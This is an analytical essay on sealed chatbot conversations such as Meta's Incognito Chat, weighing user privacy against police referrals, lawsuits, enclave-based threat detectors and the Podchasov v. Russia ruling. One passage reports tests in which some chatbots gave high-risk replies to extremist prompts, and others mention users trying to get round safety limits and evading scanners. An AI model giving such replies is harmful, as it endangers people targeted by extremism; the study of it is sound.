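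WhatsApp can see that a user opened Incognito Chat but not what the user typed, according to ChatAI's *WhatsApp’s New Incognito Chat Lets Users Talk to AI Privately* (2026). For some features, Meta may also see the user's internet address once the phone has connected to an enclave. When the model searches the web, it sends Meta a query of up to 100 characters in plain text, without the user's identity. A user who asks about his ex-girlfriend's new workplace might therefore reveal her name to Meta, but not his own. Users can turn web search off.

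Apple has used a similar design, Private Cloud Compute, since 2024 for AI requests that are too demanding for its devices. OpenAI receives ChatGPT's temporary chats in readable form, although they also disappear from the user's history.

| | Can the company read the text? | What it keeps of the text | What else it can learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Incognito Chat | No, if the enclave works as designed | Nothing | That the user opened the mode, sometimes an internet address, and unlinked web searches |
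| Apple's Private Cloud Compute | No, if the enclave works as designed | Nothing | Technical details such as the approximate size of a request |
| ChatGPT temporary chat | Yes | A copy for up to 30 days | Account details, internet address and time of use |

### Nothing to report, seize or produce

If OpenAI had designed its chatbot so that the company could not read conversations, it could not have told the FBI that the Palm Beach County man was planning to kill his ex-girlfriend. No reviewer would have read his conversations, so nobody at the company could have formed the good-faith belief that the American emergency exception requires. Christakis and Swire expect fewer referrals from companies that design their chatbots this way.

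A warrant for past conversations would produce account details but no text, and a reverse-prompt warrant would produce nothing, because the company would have no prompts to search. The newspapers suing OpenAI could not have obtained chats that OpenAI could not read either. Rules on how long a company may keep conversations would matter only for their metadata.

The text may still exist on the user's phone. Users can take screenshots, and WhatsApp lets them record what they send to its sealed system, though this setting is off by default. Police who already have a suspect can search the phone, and an opponent in a lawsuit can demand any copies the user kept. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that data can also leave the sealed system for outside tools or human safety checks.

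Sealing also helps protect the company from lawsuits. Christakis and Swire note that recent suits against chatbot companies depend on what the company knew, and that careful monitoring gives plaintiffs more evidence of that knowledge. The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs rely on the fact that employees reviewed the attacker's account. If the chats had been sealed, no employee could have read them, and the families would have had no logs to show what ChatGPT told her. They could still argue that OpenAI should have designed a safer product, but that would be harder to prove. A company therefore has a reason to seal conversations apart from protecting its users' privacy.

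### Protection without a reviewer

The model still processes every message, so it can refuse to help with an attack or direct a suicidal user to a crisis line. Christakis and Swire explain that Meta also runs separate safety classifiers inside the enclave, which can block an answer the model would have given. The system can temporarily block a user who keeps trying to get around these limits, all without Meta's staff seeing the messages or how the system responds to them.

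How much protection this gives depends on the model. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Radicalisation in closed loops* (2026) tested how chatbots responded to prompts with extremist themes. More than half of the mainstream models clearly challenged or redirected harmful ideas, but about one in 30 replies from mainstream systems was high risk. Gab.ai, a fringe chatbot, gave high-risk replies in 162 of 180 tests. Researchers can run similar tests on a chatbot whose conversations the company cannot read, because they type the prompts themselves. But they cannot learn how it answers real users, whose conversations may be longer and stranger than the test prompts.

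A sealed model also has less evidence than OpenAI's reviewers, who can look back over months of messages. If the Palm Beach County man had used Incognito Chat, each session would have started with no memory of the last.

Users can report a sealed conversation to Meta, which unseals that exchange for review. In ordinary messaging, this helps people who receive threats. But a chatbot user who plans a murder is the only person who sees the conversation and is unlikely to report it, so others would have to notice the danger some other way. In Palm Beach County, the user's ex-girlfriend could have taken the anonymous messages to the police, but linking them to him might have been harder without the chat logs.

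If the company cannot read the conversation, people who are not dangerous have much less reason to keep quiet. A new mother with unwanted thoughts of harming her baby could ask about them without worrying that an employee might misread her question and call the police.

### The dispute over sealing

Christakis proposed a "Sealed Mode" for sensitive conversations in the first part of *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?*, two months before Meta's announcement. He argues that a technical limit on what a company can read is a stronger assurance than a promise not to read it. OpenAI's experience supports him, because a court ordered it to keep deleted chats that it had told users it would erase. In the second part, Christakis concedes that a provider that cannot see a conversation "cannot step in to prevent harm".

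That concession is central to the objection that police and child protection bodies have raised, mainly about messages between people. According to Christakis and Swire, the FBI, Interpol and the British child protection charity NSPCC were among those who argued that default encryption on Instagram would create a "dark space" for child abuse material. Meta removed optional encryption from Instagram messages five days before it announced Incognito Chat, though it said it did so because few people used the feature. Christakis and Swire expect police to make a similar argument against sealed chatbots and to cite Tumbler Ridge and Strasbourg.

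Incognito Chat launched as a text-only service, so users could not upload abuse images to it. The objection is stronger for a user who asks how to win a child's trust, because if the model fails to recognise what he wants, nobody at Meta can correct the mistake or warn anyone.

Swire has long replied to such objections that police have more evidence than ever from other sources, such as location records, cloud backups and data about who contacts whom. This is a good answer when police already have a suspect, but a weaker one for proactive referrals, which are valuable mainly because they can alert police to someone they had no reason to investigate. Location records would not have led the FBI to a financial analyst in Florida. Nobody knows how many lives would be lost if companies could not read conversations, partly because OpenAI has not published the outcomes of its referrals.

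### A detector inside the enclave

OpenAI has suggested a compromise. Its security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company planned encryption that would make private chats "inaccessible to anyone else, even OpenAI", along with automated detection that could send threats to someone's life to a small team of reviewers. The law scholar Barczentewicz, who quotes Stuckey's post in *AI privilege and ChatGPT encryption*, expects people to ask whether the detector would run on the user's device or inside an enclave.

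A classifier inside an enclave could check each message and release the conversation to a reviewer only if it found a serious threat. The company could not browse other conversations. This would expose much less than the current arrangement, in which the company can read all ordinary chats.

Meta's present design prevents classifiers from alerting the company to a threat. It hides their results from the company, and even the amount of data passing to and from them, because staff might infer a result from that amount. A useful alert would also have to identify the user, but Meta built the connection to keep users anonymous, and it would have to weaken that anonymity for everyone to identify a few.

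Hal Abelson, Ross Anderson and colleagues set out the best-known objections to such detectors in *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021). They were responding to Apple's plan, later abandoned, to check photos on iPhones for known child abuse images before users uploaded them. They argued that scanning on the device searches people whom nobody suspects and gives hackers a new target. They also warned that criminals could study the scanner on their own phones and learn to evade it, and that governments could demand that it look for other material, such as political dissent.

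Some of these objections are weaker for an enclave. A detector there would scan only what the user sends to the chatbot, not the other files on the phone, and criminals could not take it apart at home. The worry about governments is just as strong, because they could turn a detector for murder plans into one for plans to attend a protest. Outside checks would give only partial protection against this. Meta lets researchers inspect its programs but keeps its models and their instructions private, so researchers might be able to confirm that an alert opens the conversation without learning what triggers the alert.

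False alarms would also undermine the promise of secrecy. Because planned attacks are so rare, even a very accurate detector would mostly flag harmless people. Either reviewers would have to open all the flagged conversations, or the system would have to send the police unchecked reports, nearly all of them wrong.

Christakis's proposal would allow human review only in narrow cases and with the user's consent. That could help a suicidal user who wants someone to step in, but not the target of an attack, because the attacker would refuse.

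### *Podchasov v. Russia*

A government could order a company to remove the technical protection that keeps it from reading conversations. Barczentewicz therefore thinks technical protection needs legal protection to last. In Europe, some of that legal protection may come from the European Court of Human Rights' judgment in *Podchasov v. Russia* (2024).

Russian law required messaging services to store the contents of all messages for six months and to give the security services whatever they needed to decrypt them. In July 2017 the security service FSB ordered Telegram to help decrypt the messages of six users suspected of terrorism-related activities. The six had used Telegram's "secret chats", which only the sender and recipient can read. Telegram refused, saying it could not decrypt them without weakening encryption for all its users. A Moscow court fined Telegram, and another ordered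 the app blocked. Anton Podchasov, a Telegram user, challenged the FSB's order in the Russian courts and lost.

The European Court found that Russia had violated Article 8. It accepted that criminals use encryption and repeated its view from *K.U. v. Finland* that confidentiality online cannot be absolute. But it held that a duty to decrypt end-to-end encrypted messages was disproportionate because it risked forcing providers to weaken encryption for everyone, including people who posed no threat. It also objected to the storage of everyone's messages and to the security services' direct access to them.

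The judgment has limits even for messaging apps. Telegram claimed that it could not decrypt six people's messages without endangering other users' messages, and Russia gave the Court no evidence to refute this. A government that found a way to read only a suspect's messages, without that risk to others, could argue that the judgment does not apply.

It is less clear whether the ruling covers a sealed chatbot. Christakis and Swire discuss the broader question of whether sealed chatbots start a new debate about encryption or continue the old one about messaging, and their arguments for each view can be applied to the ruling. Telegram carries messages between two people who have chosen how to communicate, whereas a chatbot's provider supplies one of the two parties. A state that orders Meta to keep Incognito Chat readable is therefore requiring the company to be able to see what people tell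 its own product. But Christakis and Swire also note that orders against messaging services and chatbots raise the same question of proportionality, because most of the people affected are of no interest to the police.

The Court did not examine Telegram's ordinary "cloud chats", which use encryption between the user and Telegram's server, because neither side had made arguments about them. Like cloud chats, a sealed chatbot decrypts text on a server, but in a part of the server that the company cannot read. It therefore falls between cloud chats and the secret chats that the Court protected.

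The reasoning in *Podchasov* should apply to an order to make these conversations readable, because the Court was concerned with the harm to other users, and that harm does not depend on whether a person or a machine answers. Meta designed its system so that nobody can attack one user's chats without trying to compromise the whole system. If that works, an order aimed at one suspect would endanger every user, as Telegram said of the FSB's order.

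A law requiring a detector inside the enclave would be harder to judge under *Podchasov*. The detector would check everyone's messages, but the company would see only the flagged ones, and the encryption could remain intact for the rest. A government could argue that this is the kind of alternative to weakening encryption that the Court encouraged states to seek, but a user could answer that a compulsory search of everyone's private writing is disproportionate even if people read few of the conversations. The answer might depend on how many harmless conversations the detector flagged and whether an independent body could inspect its criteria.
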